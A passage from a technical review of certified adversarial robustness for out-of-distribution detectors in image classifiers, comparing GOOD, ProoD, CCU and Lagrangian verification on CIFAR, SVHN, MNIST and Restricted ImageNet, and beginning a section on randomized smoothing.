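### Near-perfect guarantees on house numbers

GOOD100 works very well when the ID data are house numbers (SVHN), which outliers rarely resemble. At a radius of 0.03, its GAUC is 97.3% with CIFAR-100 images as OOD inputs, 98.1% with CIFAR-10, 98.9% with photographs of classrooms and 99.8% with uniform noise. The network was not trained on any of these four datasets. Its classification accuracy is 96.3%, slightly above the 95.5% that Bitterwolf and colleagues measured for an ordinary network of the same design.

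The scores are high because GOOD100 has a mean confidence of 91.5% on house numbers, while the certified limit on its confidence around a CIFAR-100 image averages 16.7%. The limits are also tight. On CIFAR-100 the strongest attack lowers the AUC to 97.7%, so the true worst-case AUC is known to within about half a percentage point.

These guarantees weaken for OOD inputs that share simple features with house numbers. The GAUC is 73.5% for blurred noise like the noise Hein and colleagues used to train ACET. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that this noise and the house numbers are similarly smooth. At a radius of 0.06, twice that used in training, the GAUC for CIFAR-100 images is still 80.6%.

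### Letters that look like digits

On MNIST, GOOD100 separates digits from the handwritten letters in EMNIST, a companion dataset, with a clean AUC of 99.0%, although it was trained without any dataset of letters. Its mean confidence on the letters is 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for Outlier Exposure. It stays most confident on letters that resemble digits, such as "i" and "l".

Yet its GAUC on the same letters, at a radius of 0.3, is only 3.3%. The certified limit on the letters' confidence averages 99.2%, higher than the mean confidence of 98.4% on real digits, so almost no digit has a confidence above the limit. The true worst-case AUC could be anywhere between 3.3% and the 53.8% reached by the strongest attacks.

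A radius of 0.3 lets every pixel change by almost a third of the full brightness range, which can turn faint strokes into strong ones. The difficulty seems to come from handwriting more than from letters themselves. The GAUC is 99.3% for printed letters from computer fonts but 1.8% for handwritten characters from other alphabets. Accuracy on the digits is 98.7%, slightly below the 99.4% of an ordinary network.

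### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is the hardest of the three tasks because its classes overlap with the outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues report the following results at a radius of 0.01. Each pair of columns gives the clean AUC and the GAUC for one OOD dataset.

| Training | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 GAUC | SVHN clean | SVHN GAUC | Classrooms clean | Classrooms GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
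| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 0% | 87.7% | 0% | 88.9% | 0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 0% | 97.6% | 0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 42.3% | 94.0% | 38.0% | 93.3% | 55.2% |
| GOOD90 | 90.2% | 81.7% | 49.6% | 91.4% | 46.9% | 90.2% | 57.7% |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.2% | 75.5% | 56.9% | 75.2% | 61.0% |

Every increase in $q$ strengthens the guarantees but worsens detection of unperturbed OOD images. GOOD100 detects them less well than an ordinary network trained without outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider the best compromise to be GOOD80, which produced the 22.7% limit for the chimpanzee. But it detects unperturbed CIFAR-100 images only slightly better than an ordinary network does, and clearly worse than Outlier Exposure.

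GOOD80's GAUC on CIFAR-100 is well above the 11.0% AUC to which an attack reduced Outlier Exposure, so GOOD80 is provably more robust at this radius, apart from sampling error in the test images. The same holds for all the other OOD datasets in the main CIFAR-10 comparison. The guarantees don't establish whether GOOD80 is more robust than ACET, because the attack left ACET's AUC well above GOOD80's GAUC.

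A score of 42.3% is weak in absolute terms, since random guessing scores 50%. The mean certified limit around a CIFAR-100 image is 64.4%, almost the same as GOOD80's mean confidence of 64.1% on CIFAR-10 images, so the two sets of values overlap heavily.

A tighter certificate wouldn't help much here. The strongest attack lowers GOOD80's AUC on CIFAR-100 to 48.2% and GOOD100's to 54.7%, which is half a point above GOOD100's guarantee. Most of the remaining problem is therefore in the networks themselves. For the handwritten letters, the interval is too wide to tell whether this is also true.

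All of these figures use a radius of 0.01, about a third of the 8/255 used in ATOM's experiments. GOOD80's GAUC on CIFAR-100 falls to 32.6% at a radius of 0.03 without retraining.

### Why the accuracy survives

Certifying class predictions with IBP lowers accuracy far more. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare GOOD100 with the house-number classifier that Gowal and colleagues certified around ID images. That classifier is 85.2% accurate at a radius of 0.01, while GOOD100 reaches 96.3% with a radius three times as large. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network from Gowal and colleagues has a verified error of 67.96%, so they could prove it correct throughout the ball for fewer than a third of the test images.

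The requirements of each certificate partly explain this. Certifying an image as a cat requires the lower bound for "cat" to exceed the upper bound for every other class, including "dog". The network must therefore respond strongly to the details that separate cats from dogs while keeping its intervals narrow around images that contain those details. Narrow intervals require weights with few cancellations, which restricts the classifier on the same images where it needs flexibility.

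The network doesn't need to tell classes apart around an OOD image, so it can satisfy the certificate by switching units off. If the input to a ReLU ranges from −0.5 to −0.1, its output interval is 0 to 0, and no uncertainty passes through that unit. When a whole layer is off, the logits are constant over the box. GOOD appears to learn this on MNIST. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that most OOD images lie in regions where the predictions are completely flat, which also made the network hard to attack because PGD had no gradient to follow. ID images enter training through the ordinary classification loss, so they don't need narrow intervals around them.

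Accuracy also depends only on which logit is largest, so a network can lose much of its confidence without making more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, GOOD80 and an ordinary network both have 90.1% accuracy, but their mean confidence on ID images is 64.1% and 95.1%, respectively. Certification instead worsens clean OOD detection, because the lower confidence on CIFAR-10 images leaves a smaller gap between them and OOD images.

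The ordinary network in this comparison has the same eight-layer architecture as GOOD, and its 90.1% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10. The ordinary DenseNet that Chen and colleagues trained reached 94.39%. Someone who gives up a deeper network to use GOOD therefore loses several points of accuracy that this comparison doesn't show.

### Verifying a detector after training

GOOD has to train a network for its certificate because IBP usually fails to certify an existing detector, as the results for GOOD0 show. Certifying an existing detector would be more convenient, and slower methods can recover some of the relations between units that IBP's boxes lose.

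Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, use Lagrangian duality, a standard technique for bounding optimisation problems. The two-unit example shows the idea. Write $s=x_1-x_2$ and $t=x_1+x_2-1$ for the inputs to the two ReLUs. For any number $m$,

$$f_1-f_2=\big[2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-ms\big]+\big[mt-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)\big]+m(s-t),$$

because the terms with $m$ add up to zero. Maximising the three parts separately gives a valid upper limit, since independent maxima can only add up to more than the joint maximum. The first two parts use the IBP intervals from −0.1 to 0.3. In the third, $s-t=1-2x_2$, so the cancellation of $x_1$ is taken into account, and the maximum is $0.2m$ for positive $m$.

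With $m=0$, the parts contribute 0.6, 0 and 0, and their total of 0.6 is the IBP limit. With $m=1.5$, they contribute 0.15, 0 and 0.3, for a total of 0.45. This lowers the certified confidence from 0.646 to 0.611, much closer to the true 0.599. The number $m$ is a multiplier that in effect penalizes disagreement between the two sides of a connection. A real network needs many multipliers, and the method adjusts them by gradient descent to lower the total. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid limit, so the proof holds even if the search stops early.

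Berrada and colleagues extend this to networks with random weights and allow the multipliers to be functions instead of numbers. They prove that some choice of functions makes the bound on an average output exact, but finding those functions is intractable in general. For detection, they use linear multipliers and solve the final softmax step exactly by checking up to $3^{10}=59{,}049$ cases for ten classes.

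Their detectors make random predictions and average them. The first is a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution for each weight. The others use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, during both training and prediction. None was trained to be easy to verify. The table compares the GAUC from ordinary bound propagation with the GAUC after optimising the multipliers. The first two networks classify digits, with EMNIST as the OOD data, and the third classifies CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

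| Network | Radius | GAUC, bound propagation | GAUC, with multipliers | AAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 2 hidden layers | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Bayesian, 2 hidden layers | 0.03 | 38.5% | 53.1% | 88.6% |
| Bayesian, 2 hidden layers | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| LeNet with dropout | 0.01 | 0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| LeNet with dropout | 0.03 | 0% | 14.1% | 57.6% |
| LeNet with dropout | 0.05 | 0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
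| VGG-64 with dropout | 0.001 | 0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

The multipliers make several empty guarantees meaningful, but the gap between the last two columns remains wide. Part of the gap may exist because the attack misses some harmful perturbations. For the Bayesian network, the AAUC rises with the radius. A larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so if the test images were the same, the attack must have missed some at the larger radius.

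The radius for CIFAR-10, 0.001, is also extremely small. An attacker may change a pixel value by only a quarter of one brightness step, so no other ordinary 8-bit image lies inside the ball. GOOD80 has a higher GAUC for the same pair of datasets, 42.3%, at ten times that radius. The networks differ in other ways, but the higher GAUC supports the judgement of Meinke and colleagues that training with IBP gives significantly better guarantees. Verifying a network after training is also slow. For VGG-64, computing the initial bounds took a median of 372 seconds per image, and optimising the multipliers took another 49.

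Berrada and colleagues obtained one further improvement by assuming a weaker adversary. They tested a small MNIST network trained with CEDA against random noise that stays within 0.04, averages to zero and is independent from pixel to pixel. The attacker may choose the distribution of the noise but not the sampled values. Bound propagation, which has to allow for the worst value at every pixel, gave a GAUC of 5.4%. Multipliers with an exponential term, which can account for independent noise tending to cancel out, raised it to 23.2%. The higher figure applies to noise from a faulty sensor, but not to an attacker who computes the perturbation pixel by pixel.

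## Certifying a separate in-or-out discriminator

GOOD uses one network both to classify inputs and to satisfy the certificate, so the classifier has to be shallow and loses accuracy. ProoD (Provable out-of-Distribution detector), by Meinke and colleagues, avoids this by using two networks. A small certified discriminator estimates the probability that an input is ID, and an ordinary deep classifier predicts the class.

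### Combining the two outputs

Let $s(x)$ be the discriminator's probability that $x$ is ID, and let $c_y(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$ on the assumption that $x$ is ID. The overall probability of class $y$ is then

$$p_y(x)=s(x)\,c_y(x)+\big(1-s(x)\big)\,\Pr[\,y\mid x\text{ is OOD}\,].$$

An OOD input belongs to none of the $K$ classes, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. Meinke and colleagues therefore set the last factor to $1/K$:

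$$p_y(x)=s(x)\,c_y(x)+\frac{1-s(x)}{K}.$$

The detection score is the largest of these probabilities. With ten classes, an input with $s=0.9$ and a top class probability of 0.95 has a confidence of 0.865. If $s$ falls to 0.05 and the classifier's output stays the same, the confidence drops to 0.14. The formula changes all class probabilities in the same way, so it preserves their order and the classifier's accuracy.

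Nothing certifies the classifier, so the bound has to allow for an attacker who drives $c_y$ all the way to 1. Substituting 1 for $c_y$ gives

$$p_y(x')\ \le\ s(x')+\frac{1-s(x')}{K}\ =\ \frac{K-1}{K}\,s(x')+\frac1K .$$

The right-hand side increases with $s$, so an upper limit on $s$ over the ball gives an upper limit on the confidence. The discriminator computes a single logit $g(x)$ and converts it to a probability with $s(x)=1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$. If IBP proves that the logit stays below $\bar g(x)$ everywhere in the ball, then

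$$\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}\mathrm{Conf}(x')\ \le\ \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar g(x)}}+\frac1K .$$

The classifier doesn't appear in this limit, so it can have any architecture. Detecting unperturbed OOD images still depends mostly on the classifier, because one trained with Outlier Exposure usually has low confidence on them even if $s$ is high. When an attack makes the classifier overconfident, the discriminator keeps the combined confidence down.

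### Training the discriminator

The discriminator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\log\big(1+e^{-g(x)}\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\log\big(1+e^{\bar g(z)}\big).$$

This is the usual loss for binary classification, except that the second term uses the certified limit $\bar g(z)$ instead of the output $g(z)$. The first term uses the ordinary output because ProoD, like GOOD, offers no protection around ID images.

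IBP has to bound only one number for the discriminator, whereas GOOD has to bound every pairwise difference between logits, of which there are 10,000 with a hundred classes. When Meinke and colleagues ran the GOOD code on CIFAR-100 with its CIFAR-10 settings, the accuracy stayed below 25%. The discriminator trained reliably on both datasets. They trained it for 1,000 epochs and gradually increased the radius and the weight of the outlier term over the first 300, although they found that 100 epochs were enough for slightly weaker results.

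The discriminator has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. It takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for the GOOD network, and adds less than a third to the memory the classifier needs. Meinke and colleagues trained ten versions with five to eight layers and different widths, and found no relation between size and performance.

On its own, the discriminator detects OOD inputs poorly. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, its clean AUC is 62.9%, compared with 90.0% for the confidence of an ordinary classifier. The discriminator is useful because an attack can change its output only a little. Its GAUC for the same pair is 57.1%.

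### Training the classifier around it

The simplest way to complete the detector is to put a classifier already trained with Outlier Exposure into the formula. Meinke and colleagues call this version ProoD-S. It has exactly the same accuracy as the original classifier and almost the same clean AUC, so it suits a deployed system that would be too expensive to retrain.

Training the classifier with the discriminator already in place gives better guarantees. This semi-joint training applies the Outlier Exposure loss, with a weight of 1 on the outlier term, to the combined probabilities $p_y$ instead of the classifier's own output.

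Only the classifier's weights change. If the discriminator's weights could change too, this loss would undo its certificate, because it contains no interval bounds.

Semi-joint training raises the GAUC on CIFAR-10 by one or two percentage points. The gain is larger on Restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs of nine types of animals. With flowers as the OOD images, the GAUC rises from 50.1% to 57.5%.

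The certified limits are the same in both versions because they depend only on the discriminator, so the gain must come from higher confidence on ID images. A likely reason is that an outlier with a low $s$ already has a nearly uniform combined prediction, so training does little to lower the classifier's own confidence on it, and confidence on similar ID images can stay higher.

### Choosing the bias shift

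The discriminator's loss gives ID images and worst-case outliers equal weight, as if half of all inputs were OOD. This makes $s$ generally low, even for many ID images, so the weak discriminator has too much influence on the ranking and clean detection worsens. Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant $\Delta\ge0$ to the discriminator's logit after training the discriminator and before training the classifier.

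If the discriminator were perfect, $e^{g(x)}$ would be the odds that $x$ is ID, and adding the shift $\Delta$ to $g(x)$ would multiply these odds by $e^\Delta$. This is the correct adjustment when ID inputs are $e^\Delta$ times as common as OOD inputs. A shift of 3 corresponds to about 20 ID inputs for every OOD input, which means about 95% of inputs are ID.

The certificate becomes weaker as the shift grows. Suppose $K=10$ and IBP proves that the discriminator's logit is at most −3 around some OOD image. Without a shift, $s$ is at most $1/(1+e^3)=0.047$, so the confidence is at most $0.9\times0.047+0.1=0.143$. A shift of 3 raises the logit's upper bound to 0, so $s$ can be as high as 0.5 and the bound on the confidence rises to 0.55.

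ID images gain confidence from the shift as well, so what matters is whether they stay above these limits. An ID image $x$ with top class probability $c(x)$ has a higher confidence than the certified limit for an OOD image $z$ when

$$\frac{K\,c(x)-1}{K-1}\;s(x)\ >\ \bar s(z),$$

where $\bar s(z)$ is the certified limit on $s$ around $z$. The fraction on the left is never more than 1. ProoD's GAUC therefore can't exceed that of its discriminator alone, for which the condition is simply $s(x)>\bar s(z)$.

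A large shift pushes both $s(x)$ and $\bar s(z)$ towards 1, and the fraction then determines the outcome of the comparison. The table continues the example with an ID image that has a discriminator logit of 0 and a top class probability of 0.95.

| Shift | Confidence on the ID image | Certified limit around the OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.525 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.910 | 0.550 |
| 6 | 0.948 | 0.957 |

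The ID image's confidence is well above the OOD image's certified limit with a shift of 3, but below it with a shift of 6. With an extremely large shift, the confidence is that of the classifier alone, and the certified limit is close to 1. Training the shift along with the classifier would push it toward such large values, because a larger shift increases confidence on ID images and so reduces their loss.

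Meinke and colleagues instead tried each whole number from 0 to 6, training a new classifier for each. They evaluated every classifier on images from the collection that supplied the training outliers. They then chose the one with the highest GAUC among those that had a better clean AUC than Outlier Exposure. If none did, they chose the one with the highest clean AUC.

This rule gave a shift of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet. For CIFAR-100 it gave 5 with outliers from OpenImages but 1 with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Those two values would correspond to 99% and 73% of inputs being ID, so in practice the shift is a tuning parameter and not an estimate of how common OOD inputs are. Someone who knows roughly how common they are could set the shift accordingly.

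### CIFAR-10 and a retrained GOOD

The main experiments use OpenImages for the outliers because of the objections to 80 Million Tiny Images. Meinke and colleagues also retrained GOOD on OpenImages to make the comparison fair. ProoD's classifier is a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. Each cell in the table gives the clean AUC, GAUC and AAUC in percent, at a radius of 0.01.

| OOD dataset | Outlier Exposure | GOOD80 | GOOD100 | Discriminator alone | ProoD |
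|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.1 / 0 / 0.9 | 76.7 / 47.1 / 57.1 | 67.8 / 48.1 / 49.7 | 62.9 / 57.1 / 57.8 | 89.8 / 46.1 / 46.8 |
| House numbers | 97.3 / 0 / 0.0 | 90.8 / 43.4 / 76.8 | 62.6 / 34.9 / 36.3 | 72.6 / 65.6 / 66.4 | 98.3 / 53.3 / 54.1 |
| Classrooms | 100.0 / 0 / 2.7 | 97.4 / 70.6 / 93.6 | 84.9 / 74.6 / 75.6 | 78.1 / 71.5 / 72.3 | 100.0 / 58.3 / 59.7 |
| Blurred noise | 99.9 / 0 / 1.5 | 96.2 / 72.9 / 89.9 | 87.0 / 76.1 / 78.1 | 59.2 / 49.7 / 50.4 | 99.9 / 38.2 / 38.8 |

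ProoD's accuracy is 94.99% and Outlier Exposure's is 94.91%, both well above GOOD80's 87.39% and GOOD100's 86.96%. The difference between ProoD and Outlier Exposure is eight test images, which is too small to be meaningful. ProoD's clean detection is also about the same as Outlier Exposure's, apart from a loss of 1.3 points on CIFAR-100.

Meinke and colleagues describe ProoD's guarantees as comparable to those of GOOD, "if slightly worse". That is generous to ProoD. Its worst case can be no better than its AAUC, which is below GOOD80's GAUC on three of the four datasets. Apart from sampling error, GOOD80 is therefore provably more robust on those three. The margin is negligible on CIFAR-100 but about 11 points on classrooms and 34 on blurred noise. On house numbers, ProoD has the better guarantee, but GOOD80's AAUC is 76.8%, so GOOD80's true worst case may still be better than ProoD's.

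Retraining also changed GOOD considerably. GOOD80 has lower accuracy and worse clean detection on CIFAR-100 than the original version, which used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, but its GAUC on CIFAR-100 is higher, at 47.1% compared with 42.3%. ProoD trained on Tiny Images has a clean AUC of 96.0% on CIFAR-100, almost equal to Outlier Exposure's 96.1%, and a GAUC of 41.9%.

The GAUC and AAUC of ProoD are never more than 1.4 points apart in the table. The attack therefore comes close to the certificate's worst case, where the classifier is completely fooled and the discriminator reaches its certified bound. A more precise verification method could hardly improve these guarantees. Uniform noise is an exception, with a GAUC of 35.0% and an AAUC of 94.7%, and Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack could lower the AAUC.

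Even within this narrow interval, ProoD is still well ahead of Outlier Exposure, whose AUC falls below 3% on every dataset in the table. On three of the four datasets, ProoD's guaranteed AUC is also higher than the AUC of retrained versions of ATOM and ACET under attack.

Results were stable across five repetitions with Tiny Images. Average accuracy was 95.60% for ProoD and 95.56% for Outlier Exposure. ProoD's GAUC averaged 42.2% on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 55.2% on blurred noise, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

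### More classes and larger images

CIFAR-100 is much harder to certify. The next table uses the same format, again with OpenImages as the source of outliers.

| OOD dataset | Outlier Exposure | Discriminator alone | ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.4 / 0 / 0.2 | 56.1 / 52.1 / 52.3 | 76.6 / 17.3 / 17.4 |
| House numbers | 92.3 / 0 / 0.0 | 61.0 / 58.2 / 58.4 | 91.5 / 19.7 / 19.8 |
| Classrooms | 100.0 / 0 / 0.7 | 70.4 / 66.9 / 67.1 | 100.0 / 22.5 / 23.1 |
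| Blurred noise | 99.5 / 0 / 0.5 | 29.6 / 26.4 / 26.5 | 98.9 / 9.0 / 9.0 |

ProoD has an accuracy of 77.16%, compared with 77.25% for Outlier Exposure, and its clean detection is slightly worse. But its GAUCs range from 9.0% to 22.5%, far worse than random ranking. A loose bound isn't the only reason they are low, since attacked CIFAR-10 images look more in-distribution to ProoD than real CIFAR-100 images in about five out of six pairs. Outlier Exposure fails in nearly all pairs, so the guarantee does reflect an improvement, but hardly one that a safety system could rely on.

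The low GAUCs have several causes. The discriminator separates the two CIFAR datasets only slightly better than chance, even before an attack. The shift of 5 then moves its output close to 1 for both ID and OOD images. Finally, a 100-class classifier is often less confident on ID images. If the top class probability is 0.6, the fraction that multiplies $s(x)$ in the comparison is only about 0.60.

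Training on Tiny Images reduces the shift to 1 and raises the GAUCs to between 23.1% and 33.9%. The better guarantee comes with a lower clean AUC on CIFAR-10 images than Outlier Exposure's (80.5% compared with 83.9%) and lower accuracy (76.79% compared with 77.28%).

Results are better on Restricted ImageNet, even though its photographs are much larger and so an attacker can change many more pixel values. Meinke and colleagues used the other ImageNet photographs as outliers and a 50-layer ResNet as the classifier. They did not train GOOD on this dataset.

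| OOD dataset | Outlier Exposure | Discriminator alone | ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.9 / 0 / 0.2 | 81.5 / 76.8 / 77.3 | 96.9 / 57.5 / 58.0 |
| Aircraft | 99.7 / 0 / 0.4 | 92.8 / 89.3 / 89.6 | 99.8 / 67.4 / 67.9 |
| Cars | 99.9 / 0 / 1.8 | 90.7 / 86.9 / 87.3 | 99.9 / 65.7 / 66.2 |
| Blurred noise | 98.0 / 0 / 1.9 | 81.0 / 74.0 / 74.8 | 98.6 / 52.7 / 53.5 |

ProoD is slightly more accurate than Outlier Exposure here, at 97.25% against 97.10%, with equal or better clean detection. All four GAUCs are above 50%. The discriminator is much stronger than on CIFAR, probably because telling animals from aircraft and cars is easier than telling one set of small photographs from another. Flowers are harder because some in-distribution photographs show insects on flowers.

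### What "almost for free" leaves out

The title of the ProoD paper describes robust detection as "(almost) for free", which is fair for accuracy. Whether it is fair for clean detection depends on the dataset, because the shift improves clean detection but weakens the guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the discriminator alone guarantees 57.1% but detects unperturbed images badly. Restoring nearly all of the clean performance lowers the guarantee by 11 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar restoration lowers it by 35 to 44 points on the three OOD datasets that contain photographs.

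On CIFAR, the discriminator takes about 16 hours to train on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and the classifier takes another 4 hours and 20 minutes. The total is close to the 21 hours that Chen and colleagues estimated for ATOM on the same type of card with a different network. Trying all seven shifts requires seven classifiers and brings the total to about 46 hours. For Restricted ImageNet, the discriminator takes 44 hours on one card, and each classifier takes 15 hours on four larger cards. Adversarial training would take even longer at this image size, and Meinke and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding to run for comparison.

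The certificate also ignores any robustness in the classifier. Meinke and colleagues combined the CIFAR-10 discriminator with an existing classifier that had been adversarially trained on ID images. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the AAUC rose only from 75.3% to 75.6%. The GAUC rose from 0 to just 14.3%, because the formula still assumes that an attacker can bring the classifier's output to 1. Such a classifier is probably also less confident on ID images, which lowers the GAUC further. A user who also wants protection around ID images can use the combination without losing accuracy, but most of its apparent robustness remains unproved.

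### A radius three times as large

A radius of 0.01 is small by the standards of adversarial training, so Meinke and colleagues evaluated the same networks at 8/255 without retraining them. ProoD's GAUCs fell from 38.2–58.3% to 30.4–50.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 52.7–67.4% to 31.6–57.0% on Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 guarantees, already very weak, fell to 8.1–18.1%.

Much of the guarantee remains at this radius, even though training never required the intervals to stay narrow there. GOOD80 retained about as much, with GAUCs from 37.5% to 61.1% on CIFAR-10.

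*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* nevertheless argues that certified defences can't compete with adversarially trained models at a radius of 8/255. The ProoD experiments don't support this for the methods they include. On CIFAR-10, the attacks reduced ATOM and ACET to AUCs below 10% on all four OOD datasets, while the certified methods stayed above 29%. But Meinke and colleagues had retrained ATOM and ACET for a radius of 0.01, so the experiments don't test models trained for 8/255.

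### Confidence far from the training data

All the guarantees so far concern small balls around individual images. ProoD has a second guarantee for inputs far from all training data. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks usually become fully confident on such inputs. Their proof requires that no two logits have the same slope in the same linear region, a condition a trained network would rarely break.

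By contrast, Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network gives nearly uniform predictions far from the training points. Its logits are sums of bell-shaped functions centred on those points. Far away, every bell-shaped function approaches zero, so all the logits do too.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, brought this property to neural networks with a method called Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). It uses the same mixture formula that ProoD later adopted, but it computes $s(x)$ from two density models:

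$$s(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\mathrm{in})}{p(x\mid\mathrm{in})+\lambda\,p(x\mid\mathrm{out})}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of OOD to ID inputs, set to 1. Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. Training fits the mixtures jointly with the classifier, using 80 Million Tiny Images as a sample of the OOD data.

The guarantee requires every OOD Gaussian to be wider than every ID Gaussian. For example, with a single one-dimensional Gaussian for each, both centred at 0, and standard deviations of 1 for ID and 2 for OOD data, the ratio of ID to OOD density at distance $r$ from the centre is $2e^{-3r^2/8}$. This ratio is 2 at the centre, 0.45 at distance 2 and less than 0.000003 at distance 6. As it approaches zero, so does $s$, and the confidence approaches $1/K$ whatever the classifier outputs. For any chosen margin, Meinke and Hein also give an explicit distance beyond which the confidence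 is within that margin of $1/K$.

CCU also limits the confidence over a ball around a point. It computes the ID density as if every ID centre were closer by the radius $R$, and the OOD density as if every OOD centre were farther away by $R$. This limit is valid but pessimistic, because usually no single point in the ball meets both conditions. In the one-dimensional example, a ball of radius 1 around 4 contains the points from 3 to 5. The limit combines the ID density at 3 with the OOD density at 5, which allows a ten-class confidence of 0.40, while the true maximum in the ball is 0.16, at 3.

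The method works around uniform noise images, which are far from the ID data. Meinke and Hein found balls around these images in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the minimum, while other detectors become highly confident somewhere inside the same balls.

However, these balls are ellipsoids in pixel space, not $\ell_\infty$ balls, because Meinke and Hein's distance gives more weight to changes in directions where ID images vary little. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate requires one of these ellipsoids to enclose the whole cube of allowed changes. For CIFAR, a cube with radius 0.01 has a half-diagonal of $0.01\sqrt{3072}\approx0.55$. The distance can weight a change in one direction up to 1,000 times as much as in another, so an ellipsoid wide enough for the cube in its narrowest direction could extend to about 550 in its widest, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

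Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CCU network with their own architecture and applied this conversion. The GAUC was 0 on every OOD dataset, including uniform noise. They stress that the zero for noise comes from the mismatch between the two kinds of ball, not from a real weakness of CCU.

CCU would have a problem with OOD photographs similar to the ID data even without the conversion, because a mixture of 100 Gaussians is too crude to assign a low ID density to a chimpanzee and a high one to a dog. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, CCU had a clean AUC of 93.0%, slightly better than Outlier Exposure, but the attack reduced it to 23.3%.

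### The guarantee from negative weights

ProoD gets low confidence far from the data without a density model by requiring every weight in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The training code defines each weight as $-e^{h}$ and adjusts $h$, so the weight can't become positive. Because this constraint lowers the logit, Meinke and colleagues start training with the last layer's bias at 3.

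The proof uses the fact that the last layer's input features have passed through a ReLU, so they are never negative. For large enough $\beta$, the features at the input $\beta x$ are $\beta Ux+d$, where the matrix $U$ and vector $d$ don't change as $\beta$ grows. If a component of $Ux$ were negative, the corresponding feature would eventually become negative, so every component must be zero or positive. If at least one is positive, that feature grows without limit. Its weight in the last layer is negative, so the logit goes to minus infinity, $s$ goes to 0 and the confidence goes to $1/K$.

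For instance, suppose one feature has weight −0.5 and grows as $0.2\beta$, the other features stay at 0, and the bias is 3. The logit is then $3-0.1\beta$. At $\beta=100$ it is −7, which limits a ten-class confidence to 0.101.

This argument, Theorem 1 in the ProoD paper, fails if $Ux=0$, because all the features are then constant along the ray. Even then, the confidence can't approach 1, because negative weights on non-negative features keep the logit at or below the bias everywhere. With a bias of 3 and a shift of 3, though, this bound would allow an $s$ of up to 0.998.

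Meinke and colleagues looked for such rays by maximising the discriminator's logit at a distance of 100 from the origin, and then at 1,000. In all 100 directions they found, $s$ still fell to 0 farther out. They also followed 100 random directions away from CIFAR-100 images. Only ProoD and GOOD ended with low confidence, and this behaviour has not been proved for GOOD.

The theorem is weaker than CCU's in that it gives no distance at which the confidence becomes low. But the same discriminator also certifies $\ell_\infty$ balls around ordinary photographs, and the negative weights had no visible effect on accuracy or detection. Like the result of Hein and colleagues, the theorem has little direct use for images. It is more useful for measurements without a fixed range, where a faulty sensor might report a number far outside the training data.

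### Later certificates

Certified $\ell_\infty$ results for OOD detection on images seem to be scarce after ProoD. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) proposes a detector called DISTRO, which adds a diffusion model to remove noise from the input. DISTRO aims to certify both accuracy on ID images and detection of OOD images. The paper also introduces a new certificate for standard detectors, which bounds the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value.

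Outside image classification, *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much a network's output can change relative to a change in its input. Multiplying the largest stretching factors of all the layers gives a bound for the whole network. The detector compresses each record into membership in learned intervals and then reconstructs it, which it does poorly for anomalies. In the certified version, the bound on the reconstructing part is close to 1, and every test point outside the learned intervals satisfied the resulting inequality. The average AUC fell from 0.908 to 0.851, so the unconstrained version remains the default. Unlike ProoD's certificate on CIFAR-10, this one clearly reduces clean performance.

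## Certifying a detector by averaging over random noise

Interval bounds require access to every layer of a network and become very loose in deep ones, so GOOD and ProoD can certify only small networks. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works for a detector of any size. It adds random noise to an input many times and averages the outputs. The guarantee follows from how much the noisy copies of the input overlap with those of its perturbed version. However, the certificate covers the noise-averaged detector, not the original one, and it bounds the Euclidean length of a perturbation rather than the change to each pixel value.

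### A safe radius for a class decision

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established the method for classifiers in 2019. Let $f$ be any classifier that returns a single class, and let $G$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. For an image $x$, the smoothed classifier returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose on the noisy copy $x+G$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ chooses that class.

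An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by its $\ell_2$ length $r$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The loss is greatest if $f$ returns the top class everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards that boundary. Only the noise in that one direction then matters, and the probability of the top class falls from $p_A$ to

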